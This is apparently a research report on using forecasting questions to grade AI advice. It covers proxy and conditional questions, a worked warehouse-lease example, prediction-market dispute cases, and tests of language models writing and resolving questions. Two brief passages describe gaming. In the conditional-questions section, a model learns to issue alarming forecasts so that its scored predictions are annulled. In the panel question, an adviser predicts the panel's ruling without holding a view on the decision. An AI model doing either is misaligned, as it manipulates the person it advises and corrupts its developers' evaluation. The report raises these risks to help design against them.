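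*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can write smaller questions whose answers shift the forecast on a larger one. It gave eight models recent news about each of 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked for a smaller question that would resolve within a given 30-day window. It then measured how far the market price of the main question had moved when the smaller one resolved. The movement averaged 0.016 bits for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.007 at a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 at the best moment in hindsight. Only three of the eight models significantly beat random timing. Scores rose with general ability, so the more capable models released since then may do better.

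Small differences in wording had large effects. Among pairs of very similar questions that both had numerical thresholds, 84% used different thresholds and 24% resolved differently. One market was on whether any jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's proxy question was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek's required both an arrest and a charge. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. Traders had already reacted by the time charges followed four days later, so the stricter question captured only 0.002 bits.

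Proxies could also help identify which forecasters to trust. Karger and colleagues hoped that those who did well on early questions would make better long-range forecasts. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those results give little reason to prefer either group's long-range forecasts.

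### Conditional questions

Advice often has the form "if you do this, that will follow", and a *conditional question* keeps that form. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) uses the example of whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters put the probability at 56% if the search engine Bing reached a 5% market share and 44% if it did not. Once Bing's share is known, Metaculus scores the forecast whose condition came true and annuls the other.

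Annulling a forecast when its condition is not met does not by itself spoil a proper scoring rule. If the condition has chance *c* of being met, annulment multiplies every forecast's expected Brier penalty by *c*, so reporting the true conditional probability still scores best. This holds only if the forecast does not affect *c*, but advice is meant to affect it. If a model tells the owner she has a 95% chance of losing money if she signs, she may decide not to sign, and the forecast is then annulled. Training could therefore teach a model to make alarming forecasts about whatever it recommends against. A developer could reduce this risk by collecting the scored forecasts separately and withholding them from the owner until she has decided.

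A correct conditional forecast can also mislead the owner about cause and effect. Suppose trade is equally likely to boom or slump, and the firm's profits have a 90% chance of rising in a boom and a 10% chance in a slump, with or without the warehouse. If she would sign the lease in 80% of booms and 20% of slumps, profits rise 74% of the time when she signs and 26% when she does not. Both forecasts would score well, but together they would suggest that the lease raises the chance of higher profits by 48 percentage points, when it has no effect.

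Questions about policy raise a related problem, according to Karger and colleagues, because they mix up whether a government will act by some date with what its action would achieve. A steep carbon tax might work well but look useless if governments adopt it only after Florida is under water. The researchers would instead ask what would happen if the policy took effect immediately. That isolates the policy's effect, but nobody can observe the answer, so they rely on panels that predict each other's judgments, which a later section explains.

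### Expert panels

When no source records the outcome, the criteria can name people to judge it. Metaculus uses Resolution Councils, each a named individual or group, for questions it thinks could be in the platform's top 1% by impact. A panel can also deal with trivial pathways. For example, a writer could ask whether experts will agree by a certain date that a competent laboratory could build an Angry Birds player, instead of waiting for someone to build one.

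A panel's drawback is that forecasters have to predict how it will rule. Gil warns that if its decisions are hard to foresee, cautious forecasters may stay away, and a corrupt arbiter could bet on the outcome and then rule in favor of that bet. For training, a panel also has some of the same weakness as grading by judges. Its advantage is that it knows what happened, though that knowledge may lead it to blame an adviser for bad luck.

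### The objection that precise criteria miss the point

Each clause a writer adds to the criteria settles one doubt but creates another way for the answer to differ from what the title suggests. Without its rule about the Department of Defense, the missile contract would have been vaguer but would probably have resolved correctly. Bettors know the problem well enough to have a slang term for someone who was right about events but lost on a technicality, Astral Codex Ten reports.

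Metaculus describes resolution criteria as "akin to a legal contract". If two careful readers understand a question differently, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own, so staff follow the text wherever they reasonably can. Writers, in turn, must make the title match the criteria. Polymarket leaves more room for judgment. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, the criteria are the primary guide, but the resolver also considers the market's spirit and original intent.

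In a discussion of *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on principles for resolving forecasts, one commenter argued that uncertainty about how a question will resolve does more harm than a few extra correct resolutions would justify. Gil would decide case by case, and sometimes allow a trusted arbiter when the writer cannot find criteria that are both clear and close to what the asker wants.

The commenter's argument is weaker for training than for a betting market, because bettors need to know the rules before they risk money, while a developer needs the recorded answer to match what happened. The developer could have someone check whether each resolved question's literal answer matched the plain meaning of its title, and then drop or rewrite the kinds of question where the two often differ.

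### Good Judgment's critique of AI-written questions

Developers would like AI to do this work because it takes skill and time. Adler (2025) reports a discouraging trial in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*. Adler leads the question team at Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. The company used a detailed prompt from one of Adler's colleagues to ask four AI systems for forecasting questions about Russia's war in Ukraine.

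ChatGPT tended to write questions about action by the United Nations, where Russia's veto in the Security Council makes most of the answers predictable. Gemini's questions relied on someone publishing exact casualty counts and positions accurate to the kilometer, and its definitions of sources created inconsistencies. Claude set a 50% threshold for changes in American and European sanctions but gave no way to measure sanctions as a percentage. Grok wrote questions that nobody could resolve until long after the fighting ended, too late to be of much use to policymakers.

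These faults are specific and believable, and they match known failure modes. But Adler published neither the questions nor a count of the bad ones, and the article acknowledges that Adler writes such questions for a living. The models are also about a year old. Good Judgment repeated the criticism in 2026 in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, again without figures. The company does use AI to help generate questions, according to its *Not So Fast*, but keeps people involved in all client work.

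Dai and colleagues' results suggest that choosing what to ask is a bigger problem than making the question resolvable. An AI resolver found 95% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions resolvable, but also 94% of those from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a far weaker model whose questions were no more informative than random timing. A human question editor would probably reject more questions from both models.

### The warehouse advice as five questions

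The question writer has to settle details that the adviser left open in the warehouse reply. In the questions below, "the next few years" means the calendar year 2029, and the firm's outside accountant resolves each question by June 30, 2030. The adviser should see the questions and give its own forecasts. Before opening the questions, the writer should confirm that every source can supply the figure, to avoid repeating Gemini's mistake.

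*1. Will container ships wait at least 50% longer for a berth at Rotterdam in 2029 than in 2026?* The wait is the time from arrival at the anchorage to mooring, including delays from strikes and storms, averaged over all container ships that call in the year. A vessel-tracking company named in the question supplies the data, using the same method for both years. A second named company is the fallback, and if neither can supply both years, the accountant annuls the question.

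This is close to the adviser's words and anyone can check it, but it leaves out containers stuck on the quay and trucks stuck at the gate. A six-week strike in 2029 could also push the average over the threshold. A forecaster who predicted "yes" would then be right, although the strike would be weak evidence about whether to take a long lease.

*2. Will the firm's own containers spend at least two days longer in Rotterdam's terminals in 2029 than in 2026?* The question compares the average stay of all the firm's containers in each year, using the firm's release records or, if those are unavailable, its trucking company's invoices. The accountant cancels the question if fewer than 100 of the firm's containers pass through in either year.

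This question measures the delay the firm itself experiences. Its weakness is that it may be annulled just when the adviser was most right, because the firm may move its cargo to Antwerp if congestion becomes bad enough. Even a correct "yes" can accompany bad advice, because a firm with slow containers has more use for a warehouse for spare stock.

*3. What will a comparable warehouse cost to rent in December 2029?* The answer is the median of written quotes from three named brokers, in euros per square meter per year before tax, for a building of the same size and age at the same distance from the port. If only two brokers reply, the accountant averages their quotes. If fewer than two reply, a named surveyor provides a valuation. The adviser gives a range of rents with probabilities, and the owner can compare the result with the rent due then under today's offer.

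This shows whether waiting would get her a cheaper lease, but not what she goes without in the meantime. The adviser might correctly predict that rents will fall, and the firm might still lose its largest customer in 2028 for lack of space.

*4. If the owner has not signed the lease by March 31, 2027, will the firm's storage and late-delivery costs from April 2027 through December 2029 be less than the lease would have cost?* The accountant compares the firm's audited accounts, or its internal accounts if there are no audited ones, with the rent and service charges in the landlord's written offer. If the firm is sold or closes, the comparison stops on that date. If the owner signs, the accountant annuls the question.

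This comes closer to her decision because it measures the cost of holding off. But some deliveries would have been late even with the warehouse, and most of a ten-year lease would still remain in 2029. Costs might also stay low only because the firm turned away orders it had no room to store, in which case the forecast would be right even though holding off would have been a mistake.

*5. Will a panel decide in early 2030 that signing in December 2026 would have served the owner better?* The panel is a logistics manager, a property valuer and an accountant from another firm, all named now and with no stake in the lease. They receive the firm's records and the owner's statement, written before she decides, of how much she values cash against guaranteed space. They decide by majority, and the remaining members replace anyone who drops out. If most of them cannot tell, the accountant annuls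 the question.

This is the only question that covers the recommendation itself, including what the owner wants, and the only one whose answer nobody can check. Suppose the adviser recommends holding off but privately expects the panel to favor whatever the owner does. The adviser could then predict the ruling correctly without having any view on the lease.

The five answers may conflict, so the owner and the developer should agree in advance how to combine them. They might let the panel's verdict decide the grade and use the other four to find where the adviser's reasoning failed. If they chose the method after seeing the answers, they could make almost any advice look good.

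## What forecasting platforms and markets show about disputed outcomes

Even careful criteria, like those for the warehouse, can fail to cover events the writer did not foresee, and someone then has to rule on the outcome. Forecasting platforms make these rulings in public, for users who have staked points or money on the answer. The rulings also matter to AI developers, because a developer who trains a model on resolved questions may get only the recorded answers, with no sign of how doubtful some of them were.

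### Staff rulings at Metaculus

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a public question on the platform. They can also withhold scores by calling a question "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, or by annulling it when the question itself is unclear. Before April 2023 they used "ambiguous" for both, so the label on an older question does not show which was unclear.

When a question is flawed, Metaculus mainly tries to be fair to people who have already made forecasts. Administrators may clarify an open question if it is new, if its criteria contradict each other, or if they can add a missing detail without changing the meaning much. A bigger change would hurt forecasters who relied on the original text, so administrators often withhold scores instead. Users need stronger evidence to point out a flaw after a question closes than while it is open, which encourages them to report problems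 early.

Administrators can also reverse a resolution if they later find that it was wrong on the information available at the time. Some questions include rules for this. An election question, for example, may resolve when the race is first called and then resolve again if the official result differs. A developer who downloaded the answers only once would miss any later corrections.

Staff rulings are simple, but users have to trust the staff. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, uses a similar system, described in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). Its employees check each outcome against sources that the contract names in advance, and a committee handles ambiguous cases. Polymarket instead gives the decision to outsiders.

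### How Polymarket and UMA settle a dispute

On Polymarket, traders buy shares that pay $1 if an outcome occurs and nothing if it does not, so the price of a share serves as a rough probability. Contested outcomes go to UMA, a separate cryptocurrency project whose token holders vote on what happened. UMA calls its system an "optimistic oracle" because it accepts a proposed answer unless somebody objects. Polymarket describes these steps:

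1. A proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, usually $750.
2. For the next two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market resolves as proposed.
3. A first challenge starts a new round with a new proposal. If someone challenges that proposal as well, the question goes to UMA's token holders.
4. People submit evidence and argue in UMA's chat server for 24 to 48 hours.
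5. The token holders vote for about 48 hours. They can side with the proposer or the challenger, declare the proposal too early, or split the payout evenly between "yes" and "no".

The winner of a dispute gets their bond back plus half of the loser's bond. Votes are weighted by the number of tokens each voter has staked, and voters commit to a choice before anyone can see the other votes. Those who vote against the final result lose some of their tokens. This penalty is supposed to make people vote honestly, but it rewards voting with the majority.

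In August 2025 UMA moved to let only users on an approved list propose outcomes, though anyone could challenge a proposal. According to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, inexperienced users had often proposed outcomes too soon, which cost them their bonds and could delay a market by up to four days. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited code for Polymarket's newer contracts and found no limit on how long a case can stay open. If the UMA process gets stuck, a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can settle the market directly.

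The bonds deter weak challenges only from people with little at stake. A challenger gains $375 by winning and loses $750 by losing, so on the bond alone a challenge is worth making only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. But a trader whose shares will pay $100,000 if the result changes could expect to profit from paying for both challenges even with a 2% chance of success. In a small market, a wrong proposal may go unchallenged because nobody is watching during the two hours allowed. PolymarketGuide's *The Market Resolution Process* describes an Astros–Dodgers baseball market that resolved wrongly, and notes that the system assumes someone is available to dispute an incorrect proposal. An error that nobody challenges leaves no record of a dispute, so a developer who filtered out disputed markets would still train on it.

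Votes are rare but growing more common. A Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of contracts reach one, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*, though the company's founder conceded that the process was "messy". Outlook Money reported that votes settled 230 contracts in April 2026, with more than $1 billion in trading volume, up from 79 contracts six months earlier. (Volume counts a share each time it changes hands, so it exceeds the amount that anyone could win or lose.)

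A small number of people decide most of these votes. Outlook Money found that nine wallets cast about half of them over three years. A Wall Street Journal investigation, which The Defiant summarized, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the contract. These figures show that some voters have had a motive to rule wrongly, but not how often they changed a result.

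### A suit, a peace deal and a bitcoin sale

In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in public in a suit between May 22 and June 30. He then went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that some traders called this a suit, while others disagreed because it lacked traditional elements such as a tie or matching pieces. Users proposed both outcomes, other users challenged both, and UMA's voters ruled "no". The market had drawn more than $200 million in trading. Losing traders complained of centralized power and subjective judgment, while UMA's co-founder denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

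Everyone could see what Zelenskyy wore, so more evidence would not have helped. The question didn't define "suit", so traders were betting on what UMA's voters thought the word meant. One large trader admitted betting on UMA's rulings rather than on the underlying facts, according to *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*.

Polymarket did define the main term of its Iran peace contract. It ran separate markets on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by each of several deadlines. The rules, which Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?* reproduces, accepted any agreement that explicitly indicated that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease". They excluded agreements that were explicitly temporary or lacked a definitive commitment to a lasting end to hostilities.

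Just before the June 15, 2026 deadline, the United States and Iran announced a deal. President Trump wrote that it was complete, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirmed that the countries had finalized a memorandum of understanding, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Traders who bet on "yes" also cited public statements that described the deal as a permanent end to military operations. Their opponents answered that negotiations were continuing, nobody had signed a final document, and parts of the arrangement were temporary, including a 60-day reopening of the Strait of Hormuz. *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* (Chepkova, 2026) describes both positions.

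Each side had some support in the rules. They required the countries to "agree", not to sign, so the missing signatures were a weak objection. But a memorandum that leaves major issues to later talks is hard to describe as a definitive and lasting end to hostilities. By June 17, "yes" had more than 99% of the voting power. That day, Trump told reporters that if he disliked the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

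Polymarket closed the market as "yes". Trading across all the deadlines totaled nearly $480 million, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026), and the market tracker Struct shows $144 million for the June 15 deadline alone. One losing trader calculated that seven token holders controlled more than half the votes in a dispute with 565 voters. At least three wallets were used both to bet on "yes" and to vote for it, which UMA's rules allow. Some of the losing traders plan to go to court.

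A follow-up contract would resolve to "yes" only if the two countries physically signed the deal by June 30, and electronic signatures did not count. Whether that happened is much easier to determine, but it is weaker evidence of whether the war is over.

The third dispute was about when evidence has to appear. Polymarket had asked whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any before May 31, 2026. Traders argued that it had, but the regulatory filing that revealed the sale came out after the deadline. The Block reported that UMA's voters ruled "no". The Defiant valued the dispute at $85 million.

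Metaculus' rules distinguish questions about what a particular source reports from questions about what is true, which use the source only as evidence. That distinction would have helped here. If the contract was about the sale itself, a late filing could still prove that the sale happened in time, but "no" was correct if the contract was about what the public could confirm by the deadline. The difference matters for training because, if the traders were right about the date, a model that correctly inferred the sale from other evidence would lose points, and the developer would see nothing unusual in the data.

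### Language models as arbiters

Researchers have begun to test language models in the voters' place, because a model can decide in minutes and has no financial stake in the outcome. Wen and colleagues collected 140,582 Polymarket events up to October 2025 and found 558 that users had disputed. Trading on those 558 totaled $972 million. Sports accounted for 31.5% of the disputes, politics for 20.4% and cryptocurrency for 16.7%.

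The researchers then tested five models on the 259 disputed markets that had reached a final ruling. They told each model to search only for information from before UMA's decision, ran it three times on every case, and took the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA in 89.6% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%, differences too small to rank the three. GPT-4o agreed in 78.4%, and a version of it built for search agreed in 71.4%. The models were also fairly consistent between runs. Qwen Max, for example, was rated "very stable" in 96% of cases.

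A model that matched every UMA ruling would also match the doubtful ones, so agreeing with UMA is not the same as being right. Agreement may also be easier than it looks, because telling a model to ignore later material does not prevent it from seeing that material. The model could have come across the ruling, or a market price that already pointed to it. Wen and colleagues also give no simple baseline, such as the score for always answering "no".

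A second test measured whether four models could predict which events would be disputed. The models received only each event's rules and timestamps, along with 12 worked examples. The test used 549 disputed and 549 undisputed events, so guessing would have been right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57.0% of the time but caught only about a third of the disputed events. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 54.1%, Qwen Max 47.3% and GPT-4o 40.0%.

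Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from unfolding events and conflicting reports, and that the clarity of the rules is not decisive. This fits the Iran contract, whose definition probably looked adequate until the memorandum appeared, but it doesn't fit the suit. Many challenges may also have been responses to premature proposals, which no one could predict from the rules. The result is therefore weak evidence against careful wording, but it does suggest that a developer can't rely on a model of that generation to screen out questions that will later be disputed.

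Kota tested ordinary questions rather than disputed ones. The sample was 1,189 yes-or-no Kalshi questions that closed after May 1, 2025, with Kalshi's own resolutions taken as the correct answers. Three models were tested: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model labeled GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o in several tables. All three received the same packet of up to ten web sources, filtered to remove anything published more than a day after the resolution date. Each model answered alone and stated its confidence, and a program combined the votes, giving more weight to confident answers.

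The combined vote was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model and 59.0% for always answering "no". Accuracy depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 59 | 66.1% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% |

Chainlink Labs, which supplies outside data to blockchains, had earlier found a similar gap between sports and politics. Kota reports that Chainlink's single-model system was right on 99.7% of sports questions and 84.3% of political ones in a sample of 1,660 heavily traded Polymarket outcomes. Sports events have a definite end and plenty of coverage. Business advice, such as the reply about the warehouse, will more often produce questions like those about companies in the bottom row. That row covers only 50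 questions, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

Adding models helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If three models that are each right 82% of the time made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time.

Accuracy fell to 76.1% when Kota let the models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Kota blames models that were confidently wrong and persuaded the others. However, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 individual answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. A net loss of two answers cannot explain a drop of about seven percentage points. Most of the drop must have occurred before the debate, perhaps because this version of the test used different prompts.

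The errors themselves are a bigger concern for training. On a question about whether the S&P 500 would pass a certain level, the models had only old forecasts to read, and all three took the lack of later figures to mean "no". On another, their sources implied Medicaid cuts of about $825 billion, above the question's $800 billion threshold, but the models answered "no" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. In all four of Kota's detailed examples of errors that didn't involve debate, the models marked a true "yes" as "no". Four selected examples can't show how common this is, but a resolver that tends to miss events would push a model's forecasts too low, as the first section explained. Newer models would probably reason better about such gaps, but they would still need someone to find the missing evidence.

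Disagreement among the three models was a useful warning, since the majority was right only 57.8% of the time when the vote was split. When all three agreed and their average confidence was above the median, they were right 97.9% of the time. This group contained 563 questions, or 47% of the sample. Kota suggests resolving these questions automatically and sending the rest to people. The confidence cutoff was set using the same questions on which accuracy was measured, so accuracy will probably be somewhat lower on new ones.

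### Four rules for an unclear case

A platform needs a rule for outcomes that don't fit the question, no matter who resolves it. The platform can follow the letter of the criteria, follow the intent behind them, annul the question, or record something between "yes" and "no". The choice changes what forecasters should predict, even when their beliefs about the world stay the same.

Take a question with a 50% chance of a clear "yes", a 20% chance of a clear "no" and a 30% chance of an unclear ending. In an unclear ending, the text would point to "no", but a panel that considered the intent would say "yes" 80% of the time. Under a proper scoring rule, the best forecast is the expected value of the recorded answer, counting only the cases that receive a score:

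| Rule for unclear endings | Best forecast | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the letter | 50% | Studying the exact wording |
| Follow the intent | 74% | Predicting the panel |
| Annul | 71% | Ignoring unclear endings |
| Split evenly | 65% | Moving toward 50% |

Following the letter of a question makes rulings easier to predict, but forecasters then spend effort on loopholes. A model trained on such rulings could become very good at finding the clause that decides a question while learning little about the subject itself, such as ports or peace talks.

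*Following the intent* keeps the recorded answer closer to what the asker wanted to know, if the resolver understands the intent and has no stake in the result. Forecasters then have to predict the resolver's decision. The Iran markets stayed open during the dispute, and as Chepkova notes, this let people trade on how the arbitrators would probably rule.

Gil's concern that unpredictable rulings keep cautious forecasters away has a mathematical basis. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that someone who wants a low average Brier score should sometimes skip a question even when they know its exact probability. For instance, a forecaster with an average of 0.16 should skip any question with a probability between 20% and 80%. If a vague question is about equally likely to be ruled either way, it falls within that range even when the facts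 are almost certain. A developer can avoid this by requiring a model to answer every question.

*Annulment* spares forecasters a score that doesn't reflect their skill, but it distorts their incentives when one outcome is more likely to be annulled than the other, as is often the case. In the warehouse question about the firm's own containers, for example, the accountant cancels the question if the firm moves most of its cargo elsewhere. Suppose there is a 60% chance that delays will reach the threshold, and that in half of those cases the firm will have moved to Antwerp. The question then has a 30% chance of a scored "yes" and a 40% chance of a scored "no", so the adviser does best by saying 43% rather than 60%. If a question can end only in "yes" or annulment, the best forecast is 100% whatever the facts. Leaving annulled questions out of a dataset can also skew what remains.

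If annulment means a refund, traders who are about to lose have a further reason to argue that the case is unclear. An even split creates the same temptation, since a "yes" share bought for 5 cents would pay 50 cents if the voters decided that they couldn't tell.

*Resolving to a probability* is more flexible than an even split. If the evidence makes it 80% likely that an event met the criteria, the resolver records 0.8, and a forecast of *q* receives a penalty of (*q* − 0.8)². The best forecast is the number the forecaster expects the resolver to record. This method is useful for training because it keeps doubtful cases in the data and marks them as doubtful. But someone has to choose the number, and forecasters will try to guess it.

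The share of votes in a UMA dispute would be a poor measure of how strongly the text supports each side. More than 99% of the voting power backed "yes" on the Iran deal, although the text gave real support to both sides. Voters lose tokens if they end up in the minority, so even those with doubts have a reason to vote for the side they expect to win.

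## Field tests of automated question writing and resolution

The language models in the dispute studies ruled on questions that people had written. To grade thousands of pieces of advice, a developer would need AI to write the questions too, and to resolve them with little human help. FutureSearch, whose guide used the Waymo example, ran the fullest test of the whole process. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025 about the rest of that year, and resolved them in January 2026.

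### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

The pipeline starts from *seeds*, texts that suggest what to ask about. Bosse and colleagues used 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of long-range revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. Without seeds, models tend to repeat themselves or drift away from current events.

For each seed, an agent (a language model that can search the web) proposed up to seven rough questions. Searching matters because, in earlier trials without it, models invented sources and wrote a question about whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when the launch had already moved to 2026. A second agent expanded each rough question into a full one with background and resolution criteria. Its instructions suggested using a proxy for anything hard to define, such as more than ten missiles fired within 24 hours for "war". It also had to set numerical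 thresholds where the outcome was most uncertain and put the question's quality ahead of faithfulness to the rough version.

This produced 14,073 draft questions, and four more agents, called verifiers, then checked each one:

| Verifier | What it checked | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether more research and better judgment should improve a forecast | "Great", the top of four grades |
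| Ambiguity | Whether terms, dates and thresholds were clear enough for readers to agree on the outcome | "Great" |
| Resolvability | Whether an AI agent could find the source and read the answer | "Very certainly yes", a chance above 95% |
| Forecast | Whether the answer was already almost certain | None in the end |

The resolvability verifier had to open the source, if one already existed, and report its current figure, on the assumption that a later agent probably couldn't open a page the verifier couldn't. Bosse and colleagues had planned to drop questions with a forecast below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. The last step removed duplicates and left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the drafts.

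FutureSearch's summary of the study, *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, argues that checking a question is much easier than writing a good one, so it is better to write many and discard most. That works for a benchmark, which can use any good question, but someone grading a particular piece of advice needs questions about that advice and can't discard nine in ten of its claims.

Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions. The paper reports that they accepted 122 (75.2%), rejected 25 (16.8%) as sound but trivial, and rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The figure of 122 is probably a misprint for 112, which fits both the total and the percentage.

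### The resolver and its error rate

Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question separately. Two had the same prompt and the third had a different one. If all three agreed, their answer stood. Otherwise a fourth agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, acted as tiebreaker. The prompt required agents to read the criteria extremely literally, write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question, and point out the argument's weakest steps so that a person could find a mistake quickly.

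The Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions. The two with the same prompt differed on 70, while each differed on 100 or more from the third, which had a different prompt, so changing the prompt made the agents' answers somewhat more independent. When there was a majority, Opus agreed with it 74% of the time. Of the questions, 436 resolved "yes" and 1,058 resolved "no", and the system annulled five.

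An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 of the questions by hand. The system had made four errors: a "yes" that should have been "no", a "no" that should have been "yes", and two answers to questions that it should have annulled. The expert annulled three questions, only one of which the system had also annulled. In one case, a US government shutdown had halted data collection. In the other two, the permitted sources did not publish the figure needed to resolve the question.

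From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulment (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the resolver is wrong on 4.9% (1.6% to 9.8%). The estimates are higher than the raw 3% and 4% because they used a uniform prior, which in effect adds one success and one failure to the sample. For annulments, that gives (3 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 3.9%.

Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. Bosse and colleagues conclude that their system matches or exceeds the quality of questions curated by people, but the interval for its annulment rate extends past 8%. The sample therefore can't show that the system's questions are annulled less often, though it does suggest that they are not much worse. The comparison is also uneven because some Metaculus questions stay open for years, which leaves more time for problems to arise.

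The savings in labor are clearer. Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance, and the slowest took 55 minutes. At the average pace, all 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours.

The researchers also checked whether stronger models forecast the answers better, as they should if the questions measure forecasting skill. The two stronger models did best, with Brier scores of 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.149 for GPT-5, while the smaller GPT-5 Mini scored 0.155 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. Resolutions that were mostly noise would not have produced such a sensible order. But Gemini 3 Pro also supplied most of the resolutions, so its score could have improved if it misread criteria the same way when forecasting and resolving. That objection doesn't apply to GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 Mini, which appeared in 99% of the random resamples of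 the data.

### When finding nothing becomes a "no"

The Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any questions. All five annulments came from Opus, which did not review the 1,368 questions on which the Gemini agents agreed. If 3.9% of the full set needed annulment, or about 58 questions, the system missed at least 53. At the low end of the interval, about 16 questions would have needed annulment, and the system would have missed about two-thirds of them. The missed questions entered the dataset with ordinary "yes" or "no" answers.

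Bosse and colleagues trace part of the problem to questions where "no" means that something did not happen. If the United States had attacked Greenland, any search would find it, so an empty search would be good evidence that no attack took place. Let *p* be the probability of an event before the search, and let *d* be the chance that a search would find it if it had happened. After an empty search, the probability is

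*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

Suppose *p*, the prior probability that an event happened, is 30%, and a search finds no sign of it. If the search finds 99% of such events, the probability that the event happened drops to 0.4%, and "no" is a safe answer. If it finds only half of them, the probability is still 18%.

The Gemini agents wrongly resolved a question about whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organizations to its main sanctions list, under either of two executive orders, between October 15 and December 31. Resolving it requires checking the sanctions records and counting the Venezuela-related additions made under those orders between those dates. The agents instead ran Google searches, found no sign of the additions, and took this as proof that they had not happened. Even a careful news search could fail, because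 news reports might name a few prominent additions without giving the total.

Another question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards on the awards pages of its Safe Streets and Roads for All program within the same dates. The agents looked in January, by which time the pages could have changed. Gemini 3 Pro read the current website, saw a "last updated" date within those dates, and answered. Depending on its prompt, Opus 4.5 either recognized that it could not verify the answer or found copies of the pages from the right period in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

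Gemini's shortcut may often give the right answer. If the date is accurate and the page lists awards, the awards were there before the end of the year. But such a date may not apply to every part of a page, and it can't show whether the awards were already there before October 15. Only the archived copies could show that, and only if the archive saved the page at the right times.

The agents had trouble with any source that required filling in a form, clicking to load content, or finding one value in a long PDF. Bosse and colleagues saw the same limits in nearly all the tools they had tried by then, though newer agents may be better. The agents could usually find the same information on another page, but not for obscure administrative events, such as whether the EU or Italy would publish a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable.

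Kota's models, which took a lack of later S&P 500 figures to mean "no", made the same mistake about a much less obscure event. The actor Glen Powell was a host in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*, but all three models answered that he was not, because the ten web sources they were given did not mention him as one.

These examples suggest a bias toward "no" but don't measure it. In the 100 questions checked by hand, one of the two wrong yes-or-no answers was "yes" and the other was "no".

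### FutureWorld's source-specific resolvers

A developer can avoid some of these errors by deciding where the answer will come from before writing the question. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that poses questions every day and trains models on the results (covered in a later section). Each evening, the system collects upcoming events from a pool of 72 websites and uses templates to turn them into questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range on April 18. A language model removes questions that are unsafe, trivial or impossible to resolve. About 2,000 remain on a typical day, and the system picks 500 of them, spread across subjects.

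Each question records its source website, address and expected resolution time. The next evening, a program written for that source retrieves the answer. For some financial and economic data, the program queries AkShare, a software library that returns structured data. If the source has not published a valid result, or the program can't reliably match the result to the question, FutureWorld marks the question as unresolved and leaves it out of the scoring.

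Over five days, 35.65% of FutureWorld's questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, while FutureSearch's system annulled only 0.3% of its questions. Timing explains some of the gap, since FutureWorld checks for an answer once, a day after asking, while Bosse and colleagues waited at least two weeks after the last deadline. FutureWorld also discards a question when the source doesn't provide an answer, whereas the Gemini agents in FutureSearch's system tended to answer it anyway.

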